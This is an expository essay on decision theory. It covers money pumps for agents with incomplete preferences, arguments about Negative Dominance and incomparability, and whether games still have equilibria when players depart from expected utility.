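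Dillenberger cites an experiment by Bellemare and colleagues (2005) as evidence that people care about stages. Participants had to fix their investment for three periods, and those who knew they would hear the result of every draw invested less than those who would hear only the final total. Dillenberger also shows that for one well-known family of preferences, which give extra weight to disappointing outcomes, splitting a lottery into enough stages can make it almost as bad as getting the worst prize for certain.

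Someone who dreads each new announcement may pay to avoid them, just as an anxious student may prefer to hear only the final grade rather than the mark for each question. But dread is part of what happens to a person, so one could count it among the outcomes and keep reduction. If she feels no dread, it is hard to see why she should care whether a given chance comes from one draw or two. Giving up reduction therefore works better as a description of how people choose than as advice on how they should.

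### Remembering refused offers

Agents with preferential gaps can avoid money pumps while relying much less on the past. In 2023 Elliott Thornley proposed that such an agent should never take an option worse than one it has already turned down. Suppose the agent can't rank an apple and an orange, and has just traded its apple for an orange. If someone offers the apple back for the orange and a cent, the agent refuses, because it would end up with the apple minus a cent, which is worse than the apple it gave up.

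The rule also deals with the money pump for completeness that relies on caution. In that pump, the agent can refuse both offers of a costlier apple. If it also refuses the free orange that comes next, the rule stops it from taking the last offer, the orange minus a cent, so it keeps the apple. Either way, it ends up with a fruit at no cost, and it has no reason to pay a cent for protection against its own later choices.

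The agent never has to act against a preference, because at the last offer it has no preference between the apple and the slightly costlier orange, and its memory only breaks the tie. The resolute risk-weighting agent, by contrast, has to turn down something it would value at 1.65 for something worth 1. Gustafsson concedes that his objection to acting against one's preferences doesn't apply here. He objects instead that the free orange counted against the costlier one but is no longer available, so taking the costlier one would not be irrational. The agent can accept this and still refuse the costlier orange, so the pump again depends on the disputed premise about caution.

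An agent can also lose by being too reluctant to trade. Suppose it can swap its apple for an orange, and then the orange for a better apple. If it accepts only trades that it prefers, it keeps the plain apple. An agent that looks ahead makes the first swap, because it prefers ending up with the better apple to keeping the plain one. Also in 2023, Sami Petersen combined the two ideas in a rule that compares whole plans and breaks ties by what was available earlier. He proved that if an agent has stable preferences and knows the tree, it never ends up with a plan it ranks below another that was available at the start, even when the tree contains chance points.

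Unexpected offers are harder. Suppose the would-be poet turned down a law firm's offer of $60,000, and ten years later the firm unexpectedly offers $59,000. She still has no preference between that job and poetry, but the rule forbids her to accept because of her earlier refusal. Petersen's results limit how much past choices can rule out, since the best available option of each kind always remains permissible. Even so, one may doubt that a refusal should bind her ten years later when she could not have foreseen the new offer.

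### Would such an agent complete its preferences?

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to get rid of them. In their example, John and David share a pizza and change its topping only if both prefer the new one. Both like pepperoni more than mushroom, but John likes anchovy least and David likes it most. As a pair, they therefore prefer pepperoni to mushroom and have a gap between anchovy and each of the other toppings.

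Suppose that on half their days John and David have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on the other half they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. One or the other vetoes each swap, so they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. If both agree to give up their vetoes, they eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. They eat as much anchovy as before, and pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom, replaces all the mushroom.

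The same deal works when one kind of day is more common. If the anchovy days come twice as often, David can agree to swap on only half of them, chosen at random. They then eat anchovy two-thirds of the time, as they would without the deal, and pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with such gaps would bind or change itself until its preferences were complete. An agent that had nothing left to gain this way would maximise a utility function.

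Thornley replied that the loss comes from the veto, because John and David decide each swap on its own. An agent with the same gaps in its preferences could instead compare policies, see that accepting both swaps is better than refusing both, and accept them. Wentworth objected that real agents seldom know which trades are coming. But an agent needs only probabilities for the offers to compare policies, and the deal between John and David requires those too. An agent that has no idea what it is missing also has no reason to change its preferences.

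The example proves that an agent with gaps in its preferences shouldn't refuse every trade it doesn't prefer, but not that the agent must fill the gaps. An agent that picks one policy and keeps to it may from then on act much like an agent with complete preferences, so the difference may hardly matter for predicting what it does next. The difference does matter for predicting what the agent would have done with slightly different offers, since a small improvement to one of two unranked policies would not have settled its choice.

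### What could settle the dispute

Nobody disputes the scores in the Allais tree, or that a sophisticated agent would pay up to $9,900 there and a resolute one nothing. Some of the remaining questions are factual. One is whether people can carry out plans they would later rather abandon, which experiments on planning can test. Advising someone to be resolute is useless if she can't do this. Another factual question is whether the risk an agent ran still matters to her once it is over. If it does, it belongs in the description of her outcomes, and her choice of the million may need no special theory. If it doesn't, she takes the million although she wants the gamble more.

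In that last case, the two sides agree about everything the agent does and wants, but disagree about what counts as rational. McClennen calls plans rational or irrational, so he thinks the sophisticated agent's mistake is paying, while Gustafsson judges single choices and thinks the mistake is turning down the gamble. No further fact about the agent would show which use of the word is correct. Money pumps can't settle the question either, because the resolute agent avoids them, and the objection is to how the agent does so.

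One problem for resolute choice is deciding when the plan begins. If the risk-weighting agent counts from before the 89% draw, it should take the million, and if it counts from after the draw, it should gamble. An agent that first hears of the tree at the choice point has no earlier plan to keep to, and an updateless agent would have to decide how far back its original beliefs go. The agent can't use its preferences to choose a starting point, because what it prefers depends on the starting point. Agents with gaps in their preferences must also decide how long to remember a refusal, but less is at stake for them, because a new starting point never requires them to give up something they prefer.

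## Whether a gamble can be better when none of its outcomes is

An agent with preferential gaps can avoid money pumps by remembering what it has turned down, but it still needs a way to rank lotteries. Suppose it prefers one option to another exactly when every utility function in some set gives the first a higher expected utility. It may then prefer a coin toss between two desserts to a third dessert, even though it prefers neither of the two to the third. That seems odd, because the agent will end up eating one of those two desserts however the coin lands.

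### The case for Negative Dominance

Negative Dominance forbids such preferences by requiring that an agent prefer one lottery to another only if she prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, illustrates the principle with a consumer who wants more apples and more oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. Here (4, −2) means gaining four apples and losing two oranges, and (0, 0) means keeping what she has. She has a preferential gap between (0, 0) and each of (4, −2) and (−2, 4), meaning that she neither prefers one option to the other nor is indifferent between them.

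Someone now offers her a coin toss that gives (4, −2) on heads and (−2, 4) on tails. On average she gains an apple and an orange, and she would prefer (1, 1) to (0, 0). If she values each fruit linearly and is neutral about risk, it seems that she should prefer the toss to what she has. But she will get the result of one trade or the other, not the average, and she prefers neither result to what she has.

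Hardly anyone disputes that an agent with complete preferences should not prefer gamble X to gamble Y if it prefers no outcome of X to any outcome of Y. Such an agent finds every outcome of Y at least as good as every outcome of X, so it has no reason to prefer X. Even Buchak's risk-weighting agents follow this principle, since they never value a gamble above its best outcome or below its worst. The argument doesn't cover agents with incomplete preferences, because they may not prefer X's outcomes and yet not find Y's at least as good.

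In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman gives a further argument, which also works with fruit. Suppose the consumer can keep what she has or make either trade. She has no preference among the three options, so it seems she may choose any of them. Now suppose she can only keep what she has or toss a coin to decide between the two trades. If averages determine what she should choose, she must toss the coin. She may then keep her fruit when she can pick a trade herself, but not when a coin would pick it for her.

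Someone who hates making decisions or loves coin tosses might have such preferences. A parent who would rather toss a coin to decide which of her children gets a treat than give it to one of them outright has another reason to value the toss itself. Lederman therefore applies the principle only to people who care about gambles solely for their prizes.

As with the desserts, an agent that accepts only options that are best on at least one of its utility functions avoids the oddity, because it is not allowed to keep its fruit in either case. But this agent is allowed to keep its fruit when either trade is available alone. Lederman finds it implausible that it must give up its fruit when both trades are available.

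### A contradiction from simpler gambles

One could blame the conflict on the use of averages, since they don't show whether she gains one fruit at the expense of the other. In the original toss, she gets more of one fruit only by losing some of the other. A toss between (4, 4) and (−2, −2) has the same average, (1, 1), but in that toss she either gains both fruits or loses both.

Averages look safer when only one fruit varies. If the consumer values apples linearly and is neutral about risk, then a coin toss to win or lose four apples is exactly as good to her as no toss. That is little more than what "linearly" and "neutral about risk" mean. But Lederman proves that even this limited use of averages leads to trouble. The following five conditions are inconsistent:

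- An outcome with at least as much of both fruits as another is at least as good.
- An outcome is at least as good as another only if it has at least as much of both fruits.
- A lottery in which only one fruit varies is exactly as good as its average.
- Preferences satisfy independence.
- Preferences satisfy Negative Dominance.

The proof uses three lotteries. In each of them, all the listed outcomes are equally likely.

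| Lottery | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| First | (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4), (0, −4) |
| Second | (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4), (4, −4) |
| Third | (4, −2), (−2, 4) |

1. A toss to win or lose four apples is as good as (0, 0), and so is a toss to win or lose four oranges. The first lottery is an even mixture of these two tosses, so by independence it is also as good as (0, 0).
2. The second lottery adds four oranges to the outcome that loses apples and four apples to the outcome that loses oranges. By independence, the agent prefers it to the first lottery, and therefore to (0, 0).
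3. Two outcomes of the second lottery, (4, 0) and (4, −4), differ only in oranges. An even chance of each is as good as (4, −2). Likewise, an even chance of (−4, 4) and (0, 4) is as good as (−2, 4). By independence, the agent can replace each pair with its average, so the third lottery is as good as the second.
4. The agent therefore prefers the third lottery to (0, 0). But it prefers neither of that lottery's outcomes to (0, 0), which violates Negative Dominance.

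### How much the proof needs

The second condition is stricter than it needs to be. It implies that the consumer couldn't rank even keeping one orange against swapping it for a hundred apples. The proof still works if she accepts any trade that gives her at least three times as much fruit as she gives up. The two trades in the example give her only twice as much, so she still can't rank them against what she has.

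The agent need not be risk-neutral either. A stronger version of Lederman's theorem makes only two assumptions about lotteries over one fruit. First, every such lottery is exactly as good as some sure outcome between its best and worst results. Second, any amount of the fruit between two others is exactly as good as some lottery over those two. The agent can therefore value each additional apple less than the last.

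The proof needs a rich enough set of outcomes, because it replaces lotteries with sure outcomes that lie between their prizes. This is impossible if the only options are, say, three particular careers. The proof also needs two trades that the consumer can't rank against what she has, with a point between them that she prefers to what she has. Here that point is (1, 1), which lies halfway between the two trades. If her preferences had gaps only for trades that gain apples, there might be no such point. But it is hard to see why someone who can't settle on a rate of exchange would have trouble with trades in only one direction.

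An agent can satisfy both independence and Negative Dominance if it stops ranking lotteries by their average amount of fruit, even when only one kind of fruit is at stake. It might prefer one lottery to another only when every utility function that increases with both fruits ranks it higher. Such an agent would be so reluctant to gamble that it would not prefer a coin toss between winning a hundred apples and losing one apple over not tossing.

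### Keeping the principle without full independence

Lederman also constructs a theory that keeps Negative Dominance and restricts independence. In this theory, a lottery is as good as its average if the agent can rank all its outcomes against one another. The agent also prefers a lottery to any other that it stochastically dominates. Lederman proves that these rules are consistent with Negative Dominance and with the first two conditions about fruit. The toss between (4, 4) and (−2, −2) is as good as (1, 1), so the consumer should take it. The toss between the two trades isn't as good as (1, 1), and she may decline it. Independence still holds for any three lotteries whose outcomes she can all rank against one another.

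In the version that Lederman uses to prove consistency, independence fails at both the first and the third step of the argument above. Blocking either step would be enough to stop the argument, and Lederman leaves open whether a theory this strong could keep the first step.

These failures have little in common with the Allais choices. The usual defence of those choices is that mixing in a third lottery can change how secure the agent is. Here the agent is risk-neutral about each fruit separately, and finds an even chance of (4, 0) and (4, −4) exactly as good as (4, −2). Yet swapping one for the other inside a larger lottery changes how good the agent finds that lottery. Lederman would like an explanation for this before accepting the theory.

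An agent that follows this theory is still less exploitable than one that follows Buchak's. It never prefers a lottery with a lower average of either fruit, so mixing can turn one of its preferences into a gap but can't reverse it. Gustafsson's ticket pump for independence requires a reversal, and the stronger forms of his argument assume complete preferences, which this agent lacks.

A different difficulty appears when the consumer can toss the coin many times. After a hundred tosses, she has a 99.9% chance of having more apples and more oranges than she started with. Lederman's theory implies that she should prefer the whole series to nothing. To see why, suppose that after the last toss she throws away some of whichever fruit she did better on, until she has gained or lost the same number of each. This can only make her result worse. Even then, she can rank all the possible results against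 one another, and she gains about 76 of each fruit on average.

Much like Samuelson's colleague, she therefore prefers a hundred tosses to none but doesn't prefer a single toss to none. These preferences are consistent, because the series has outcomes that she prefers to what she has, and a single toss doesn't. But they suggest that Negative Dominance matters in practice mainly for choices that people face once or a few times.

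### Pay and holidays

Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance. In their counterexample, someone with a job offer can choose between a fixed package of $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday and a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. She might have no preference between the fixed package and either possible result of the toss. But the toss gives her $150,000 and 30 days on average, which is worse than the fixed package in both respects. If she values money and holidays linearly, she would presumably prefer the fixed package to the toss, which violates Negative Dominance.

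Francis and Gustafsson turn Schoenfield's charge of fetishism against Negative Dominance, which they say involves an "overall-ranking fetish". The principle makes the agent care whether she prefers one outcome to another overall, in addition to caring about the pay and holidays that give her reasons for that preference.

The table shows where the preference comes from by giving the total value of each option at three prices for a day's holiday.

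| Value of a day | Plain option | $100,000 and 55 days | $200,000 and 5 days | Coin toss (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $195,000 | $155,000 | $205,000 | $180,000 |
| $2,000 | $230,000 | $210,000 | $210,000 | $210,000 |
| $4,000 | $300,000 | $320,000 | $220,000 | $270,000 |

If she regards all three prices as reasonable, she can't rank the plain option against either of the other packages. But at every price, the plain option beats the toss and at least one of those packages. Negative Dominance requires a single package that the plain option beats at every price, and there isn't one. The same is true of the fruit, where every way of weighing apples against oranges favours one of the two trades, but not always the same one.

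The example works only if she takes seriously both that a day off may be worth less than about $1,333 and that it may be worth more than $3,000. That is a wide range, but a reader who objects to it can change the numbers.

Francis and Gustafsson's second case comes from a theory of population ethics that Gustafsson proposed in 2020. On this theory, a higher quality of life makes an outcome better, but a large enough difference in population size makes two outcomes incomparable. Suppose that people live better in A and in B than in C, but A's population is far smaller than C's and B's is larger than C's by the same number. Then neither A nor B is better than C. A lottery with equal chances of A and B has the same expected population as C and guarantees a higher quality of life, so the theory ranks it above C. This case is more persuasive than the one about pay, because the lottery's advantage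 is certain rather than an average of a gain and a loss.

Lederman would still want to know why a person who cares only about prizes must prefer a lottery when she prefers none of its prizes. He suggests an answer for people who think that, of any two options, either one is better or they are equally good, but that it can be vague which of these is true. Perhaps it is vague whether the consumer would be better off with (4, −2), and vague whether she would be better off with (−2, 4), but definitely true that the toss is better than what she has. She could then reasonably prefer the toss because it is definitely better, even though neither trade is definitely better.

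People who think that two options can be neither equally good nor one better than the other, and that this isn't due to vagueness, can't give that answer. They can follow Francis and Gustafsson and count pay and holidays separately. But Lederman doubts that someone should look after the prospects of each good she cares about as if that good had interests of its own.

### Two people and two careers

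The next argument replaces the two goods with two people, who, unlike goods, have interests. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears use it in *Share the Sugar* (2024) to challenge incomparability in general. It concerns which outcomes are better overall rather than what one agent prefers, so here Negative Dominance means that one lottery is better than another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second.

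Suppose a life as an artist and a life as a banker are incomparable, and an extra $1,000 for the artist doesn't change that. One coin toss determines the careers of two people and affects nobody else.

| | Lottery 1, heads | Lottery 1, tails | Lottery 2, heads | Lottery 2, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Artist | Banker | Artist with $1,000 more | Banker |
| Second person | Banker | Artist | Artist | Banker |

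Lottery 1 always produces one artist and one banker. Lottery 2 produces either two artists, one of them slightly richer, or two bankers. If the careers are incomparable for each person, two artists or two bankers seem neither better nor worse than one of each. If so, neither outcome of Lottery 2 is better than either outcome of Lottery 1, and Negative Dominance implies that Lottery 2 isn't better.

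But each person has an even chance of each career in both lotteries, and only Lottery 2 offers the first person the extra money. Lottery 2 therefore improves the first person's chances and leaves the other's the same. Tarsney and colleagues conclude that Lottery 2 is better, by a principle they call Personal Good. The principle applies only when each person is as likely to exist under one lottery as under the other. One lottery is then better than another if, for any given life, it gives each person at least as high a chance of a life at least that good, and it gives someone a higher chance. Personal Good extends the Pareto principle, that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else, to lotteries.

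The argument also depends on two other substantial premises. The first is that if two outcomes differ only in one person's life, and the two possible lives are incomparable for that person, then the outcomes are incomparable overall. The second is that if an outcome is incomparable with two others, one person's life can be made slightly better or slightly worse without changing that. Neither premise has to hold in every case, since one case like the one in the table is enough for a contradiction.

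Someone might object that the outcomes of Lottery 2 could be better because two people with the same career are more equal. Tarsney and colleagues answer that one could then add the $1,000 to Lottery 1 instead. Personal Good would then favour Lottery 1, even though neither of its outcomes would be better than either outcome of Lottery 2.

Giving up independence let us keep Negative Dominance in the fruit example, but it doesn't help with the two-person argument. That argument uses only stochastic dominance to compare each person's chances, without mixing lotteries or averaging anything. Lederman's theory can combine Negative Dominance with Personal Good if each person's possible lives are fully ranked, but not if two lives are incomparable for the person who might live them.

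The argument also applies to views about creating people. Some philosophers hold that adding a person whose life is only slightly good makes the world neither better nor worse, but doesn't leave it exactly as good either. This helps them avoid the conclusion that a huge population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. If we replace "banker" in the table with "never born" and "artist" with a slightly good life, Lottery 1 creates exactly one of the two people, and Lottery 2 creates both or neither. Each person has a 50% chance of existing in both lotteries, so Personal Good still applies and again conflicts with Negative Dominance.

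Tarsney and colleagues extend the argument to groups by replacing "artist" and "banker" with two patterns of lives across a group. Someone may think that any two lives can be ranked, but that there is no exact rate at which greater total welfare makes up for greater inequality. If swapping one pattern for the other always makes two outcomes incomparable, the same contradiction follows.

### Which premise to give up

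Tarsney and colleagues think that defenders of incomparability would do best to reject Negative Dominance, especially if they regard incomparability as indeterminacy between several complete rankings. A simple example shows why this is the natural choice for them. Suppose that an artist's life scores 10 and a banker's 6 on one ranking, that these scores are reversed on another, and that the extra money adds 1 to either life. On both rankings, Lottery 1 has a total of 16 whichever way the coin lands. Lottery 2 has a total of 21 or 12 on the first ranking and 13 or 20 on the second, which averages 16.5 on each. Lottery 2 is therefore better on both rankings. On each ranking, one of its outcomes is also better than Lottery 1's, but it is a different outcome on each.

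Anyone who rejects Negative Dominance must also reject the view of Schoenfield, and of Bales, Cohen and Handfield, that an agent may take either of two gambles whenever it is certain that neither will turn out better. That view implies Negative Dominance, because if no outcome of one gamble is better than any outcome of the other, then no outcome is better than its counterpart in the same state.

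Lederman gives a reason to think that this price is low. Put in terms of fruit, his example compares a gamble over apples with a gamble over oranges:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Apple gamble | Lose four apples | Gain four apples |
| Orange gamble | Lose two oranges | Gain four oranges |

For someone who values each fruit linearly, the apple gamble is worth nothing on average and the orange gamble is worth one orange, so she should prefer the orange gamble. But whichever way the coin lands, she has a gap between the two results, so reasoning state by state permits her to take the apple gamble. The view therefore conflicts with the ordinary treatment of gambles over a single good. The rule Hare described, which lets the agent use a different utility function in each state, is even worse. It permits her to turn down a coin toss that would win her a hundred apples on heads and lose her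 one on tails.

People who reason state by state can reject Personal Good instead. In the table of careers, the second person would be an artist on heads in one lottery and a banker on heads in the other. Personal Good implies that the two lotteries are equally good for that person, because the chances of each career are the same. On the state-by-state view, the lotteries may be incomparable for that person, since the two careers are incomparable however the coin lands. But people who hold this view must then say that Lottery 2 need not be better overall, even though it gives everyone the same chances of each career as the other lottery and gives one person a chance of extra money.

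Egalitarians may also reject Personal Good because it leaves no room for a separate concern about how equal people's lives turn out to be. This objection is serious when one person would end up much worse off than another, but it has less force here because neither the artist nor the banker is worse off than the other.

One could also keep both principles and conclude that nothing is incomparable. Lederman thinks the fruit puzzle alone gives only weak support for this. One can rank bundles of dollar bills by counting them, even if there is no fact about which of two casino gambles is worth more. Similarly, the ranking of lotteries may be messy without casting doubt on any account of which outcomes are better. And if someone knows that neither of two outcomes is better for her, and nothing else is at stake, it is unclear what reason anyone could give her to form a preference between them.

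## Whether games still have equilibria

Few people are ever offered anything like the Allais gambles, but an agent with unusual preferences over lotteries can still face troublesome ones in games, which economists define as situations where each person's result depends on what the others choose. In many games, players do better by being unpredictable. If a penalty taker always shoots left, the goalkeeper will soon learn to dive that way. The taker does better with a mixed strategy, which is a lottery she makes for herself by picking among her actions with fixed probabilities.

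Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. If a game has none, then whatever advice we give the players, at least one of them will do better by ignoring it when the others follow it. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium, provided that the players can randomise over their actions and that they maximise expected utility.

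### What Nash's proof needs

The proof that an equilibrium exists uses each player's best replies to every combination of strategies. If preferences are continuous and any mixture of two best replies is also a best reply, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is a combination in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. Expected utility maximisers meet the condition about mixtures because a mixture of two strategies with the same expected utility also has that expected utility.

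Von Neumann and Morgenstern wondered in their 1944 book what could replace expected utility without destroying their solution for two-person games. One possible answer is a preference for mixing. Crawford (1990) points out in *Equilibrium without Independence* that the proof that an equilibrium exists still works if players prefer a mixture of two equally good strategies to either one. The proof can fail for players who dislike mixing, such as risk-weighting agents that square probabilities.

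### A game without an equilibrium

Row chooses Top or Bottom while Column chooses Left or Right. The table gives their utilities.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Row 1, Column 1 | Row 1, Column 0 |
| Bottom | Row 2, Column 0 | Row 0, Column 1 |

No pair of definite actions is an equilibrium. If Row plays Top, Column plays Left, and Row then prefers Bottom. If Row plays Bottom, Column plays Right, and Row then prefers Top. Any equilibrium therefore involves mixing. Column maximises expected utility and is willing to mix only if Row is equally likely to play Top and Bottom.

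Suppose Row uses risk-weighted utility and squares probabilities. If Column plays Left with probability q, Top is worth 1 to her and Bottom is worth 2q², so she is indifferent when q is about 0.707. An even mixture of Top and Bottom then gives her an 85.4% chance of at least 1 and a 35.4% chance of 2, for a score of 0.729 + 0.125, or 0.854. Either action alone scores 1, so she prefers it to this mixture. She also prefers either action to any other mixture, and at any other value of q she plays the better action. Row never mixes, so the game has no Nash equilibrium.

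Other versions of Row do have an equilibrium. The table compares four versions, including one who takes the square root of chances and one who uses the weighted formula that satisfies betweenness, with a weight of 11 on getting nothing. It uses the equilibrium value of q for every Row except the one who squares chances, for whom it uses the value that makes her indifferent.

| How Row values lotteries | Chance of Left | Top | Bottom | Even mixture | Equilibrium? |
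|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Squares chances | 0.707 | 1 | 1 | 0.854 | No |
| Weight of 11 on nothing | 0.917 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Square root of chances | 0.333 | 1 | 1.155 | 1.225 | Yes |

Disliking mixtures of equally good options removes the equilibrium. Violating independence doesn't by itself remove it. The third Row violates independence by making the common Allais choices, and the game still has an equilibrium.

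This dislike is not rare. Crawford cites an experiment in which Coombs and Huang asked people to rank two lotteries and a mixture of them. They found that 45% of the rankings were inconsistent with expected utility, and about two-fifths of those showed a dislike of mixing. Even an expected utility maximiser can appear to dislike mixing if she has to prepare before she knows the result. For example, someone who is equally happy to be sent to Oslo or Cairo may object to letting a coin toss decide if she has to pack before the toss.

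A few games still have an equilibrium when players dislike mixtures. In matching pennies with equal stakes, an opponent who plays heads half the time leaves the player with an even chance of winning whatever she does, so she loses nothing by mixing. Slightly unequal stakes are enough to destroy this equilibrium. For two-person games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that such an equilibrium exists only if each payoff appears equally often in every row and in every column of the payoff table.

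### Equilibrium in beliefs

Crawford's solution is to drop the requirement that a player be as uncertain about her own action as her opponent is. In what he calls an equilibrium in beliefs, each player assigns positive probability only to strategies that are best for the other player, given that player's own beliefs. In the example, Column thinks Row is equally likely to play Top and Bottom, though Row knows which she will play, and Row thinks Column will play Left with probability 0.707.

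Such an equilibrium exists in every finite game with continuous preferences, whether or not the players like mixing. To prove this, Crawford replaces each player with an imaginary one who accepts any mixture of the strategies the real player finds acceptable. The imaginary players have a Nash equilibrium, and its probabilities serve as the real players' beliefs. If nobody dislikes mixing, the two kinds of equilibrium are the same.

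The concept also allows predictions. If the prize for Bottom against Left rises from 2 to 3, the chance of Left that keeps Row indifferent falls from 0.5 to 0.333 under expected utility, and from 0.707 to 0.577 if she squares chances. In both cases Column's belief about Row stays the same, because it depends only on Column's utilities. Crawford finds that predictions also resemble those of expected utility in other games whose players dislike mixing. When players like mixing, a change in payoffs can have the opposite of its effect under expected utility.

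The weak point is the source of Column's belief. If Column had any idea how Row breaks ties, he would no longer think both actions equally likely, and the equilibrium would fail. Expected utility theory has a milder version of this problem, since an indifferent player has no reason to mix in exactly the right proportions. But she is willing to, whereas a Row who squares chances refuses. Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger showed what two expected utility maximisers must know about each other for their beliefs to be in equilibrium, and *Epistemic conditions for equilibrium in beliefs without independence* (1996) extends their result to a large class of other preferences. Neither result explains how the players came to have those beliefs.

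### Whose draw comes first

In *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991) try dropping reduction, so that players value a lottery stage by stage, starting from the last. When two players use mixed strategies, each makes a random draw. The players choose simultaneously, but each may think of either draw as coming first.

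Suppose that Row squares chances, that Column plays Left with probability 0.707, and that Row considers an even mixture.

- If she pictures her own draw first, it leads either to Top, worth 1, or to Bottom against an uncertain Column, also worth 1. The mixture is therefore worth 1. She is willing to mix, and the game has a Nash equilibrium.
- If she pictures Column's draw first, her mixture is worth 1.25 against Left and 0.25 against Right. A 0.707 chance of the better of these is worth 0.75, so she refuses to mix, and the game still has no equilibrium.

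Dekel and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists if every player pictures her own draw happening before the other players' draws. If a player pictures hers second, mixtures of her best replies are best replies in every game only if she maximises expected utility. Dekel and colleagues leave open whether an equilibrium could be proved to exist another way in that case. So dropping reduction helps only if players picture their own draws first, and the rules of a simultaneous game don't favour either order.

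A player might not carry out the action her own draw selects. For example, the Row who takes square roots mixes evenly in equilibrium, although Bottom is worth 1.155 to her and Top only 1. If her coin selects Top, she would rather play Bottom. Dekel and colleagues compare three ways to deal with this.

One approach follows Machina and assumes that the risk a player has already borne still affects what she wants. She then plays Top willingly, and the players carry out every Nash equilibrium. But backward reasoning no longer works, because the value of a choice late in the game depends on branches the players can no longer reach. In the paper's example, which is essentially a game where players see every earlier move, three equilibria remain.

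Alternatively, she applies the same preferences before and after the draw, as the economists Edi Karni and Zvi Safra proposed. Players who dislike mixing then carry out any equilibrium, but the game may not have one. If players like mixing, the game has an equilibrium, but they may not carry it out. To guarantee that an equilibrium exists and that players carry it out, we are led to assume betweenness, which makes players indifferent to mixing options they rank equally. This is a stronger argument for betweenness than its intuitive appeal, at least for anyone who wants the usual tools of game theory to work for people who make the Allais choices.

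The remaining option is to drop the assumption that players reduce compound lotteries, and to have each player picture her own random draw as happening before her opponent's. Row then mixes only between actions she finds equally good, so she has no reason to reject the one her draw selects.

### Lotteries that settle a cycle

Allowing lotteries can also solve a problem that arises with sure outcomes. The candidate in Gustafsson's money pump has no best choice, because he considers each of the three professorships worse than one of the others. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, describes a survey by Kenneth May in which 17 of 62 students had cyclic preferences among three hypothetical marriage partners. All 17 cycles ran in the same direction, because each partner beat the next on two of three qualities: intelligence, looks and wealth.

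Fishburn's theory starts from a number φ(a, b) for each pair of outcomes. It is positive if the agent prefers a to b, and φ(b, a) is the same number with the opposite sign. For lotteries p and q,

φ(p, q) = the sum, over all pairs of outcomes, of p(a) × q(b) × φ(a, b),

and the agent prefers p if the total is positive. Expected utility is the special case in which φ(a, b) is the difference between two utilities.

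Suppose an agent prefers rock to scissors, scissors to paper and paper to rock, each by 1. It is offered a choice between rock for certain and a lottery that gives each of the three with probability 1/3. Compared with rock, the lottery's chance of paper adds 1/3, its chance of scissors subtracts 1/3 and its chance of rock adds nothing. The total is zero, so the agent is indifferent. The same holds for paper and scissors, and therefore for every mixture of the three. The agent prefers no other lottery to this one, but for every other lottery there is something it prefers. For example, it prefers paper by 1/4 to a lottery with a 50% chance of rock and a 25% chance each of paper and scissors.

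An unbeaten lottery exists for any finite set of outcomes, even if the preferences cycle. The proof uses a game between the agent and a copy of itself, in which each names an outcome and the player who names the preferred one collects φ from the other. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player has a mixed strategy that guarantees at least the value of the game, which is zero because the game treats both players alike. That strategy is a lottery that at worst breaks even against any other. In a three-way cycle, each outcome's probability is proportional to the strength of the preference between the other two.

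Preferences over lotteries can also cycle when an agent ranks sure outcomes in the ordinary way. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, discuss an agent that prefers whichever lottery is more likely to produce the better outcome. For example, suppose three dice are numbered 2, 4 and 9; 1, 6 and 8; and 3, 5 and 7, with each number appearing twice. The first die beats the second with probability 5/9, the second beats the third with the same probability, and the third beats the first with the same probability.

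Regret leads to preferences of the same form if the agent compares each prize it might win with each prize the other lottery might have paid. According to *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet* (Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan, 2023), only one family of regret functions avoids cycles. The paper also shows that regret can explain the Allais choices if a large gap between prizes matters more than the two smaller gaps that make it up, taken together. Suppose that φ is 11 for $1 million over nothing and 1 for $5 million over $1 million. Under expected utility, φ must then be 12 for $5 million over nothing. If it is 13 instead, the agent prefers A to B by 0.01 and D to C by 0.079.

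These agents don't mind mixing options they rank equally, so Nash's argument works for them too. Fishburn and Robert Rosenthal proved this in *Noncooperative games and nontransitive preferences* (1986), where mixed strategies both hide a player's action from opponents and resolve the cycle in the player's own preferences. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) similarly proves that equilibrium prices exist for every combination of such preferences in markets where people buy chances of getting indivisible goods.

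### After the draw

Fishburn answers the money-pump objection with the unbeaten lottery. Brandl and Brandt add that a money pump splits up the options, so the agent never gets to choose from all the mixtures at once. If the candidate's three preferences are equally strong and he can hold a lottery with a one-third chance of each post, he has no reason to pay for a swap.

But he is only indifferent between the lottery and each post, so the dean could tempt him away from the lottery by adding a dollar to one of the posts. The larger problem is that once the lottery is drawn and he becomes, say, a full professor, he again prefers the assistant post, and the dean can start charging him for swaps. To avoid losing money this way, he must refuse an offer he prefers, as a resolute agent would.

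The reply is much better when the mixture can itself be adopted. In an example from Brandl and Brandt, 100 delegates vote on ways to divide a budget. A majority of 70 to 30 prefers plan A to plan B, while majorities of 55 to 45 prefer B to C and C to A. The unbeaten mixture is one-sixth A, one-sixth B and two-thirds C. Since a mixture of budgets is itself a budget, the delegates can adopt it without a draw. It also stays unbeaten if they withdraw a plan that it doesn't use. The example assumes that the delegates value mixtures of budgets according to Fishburn's formula for lotteries. This assumption leaves out diminishing returns to spending.

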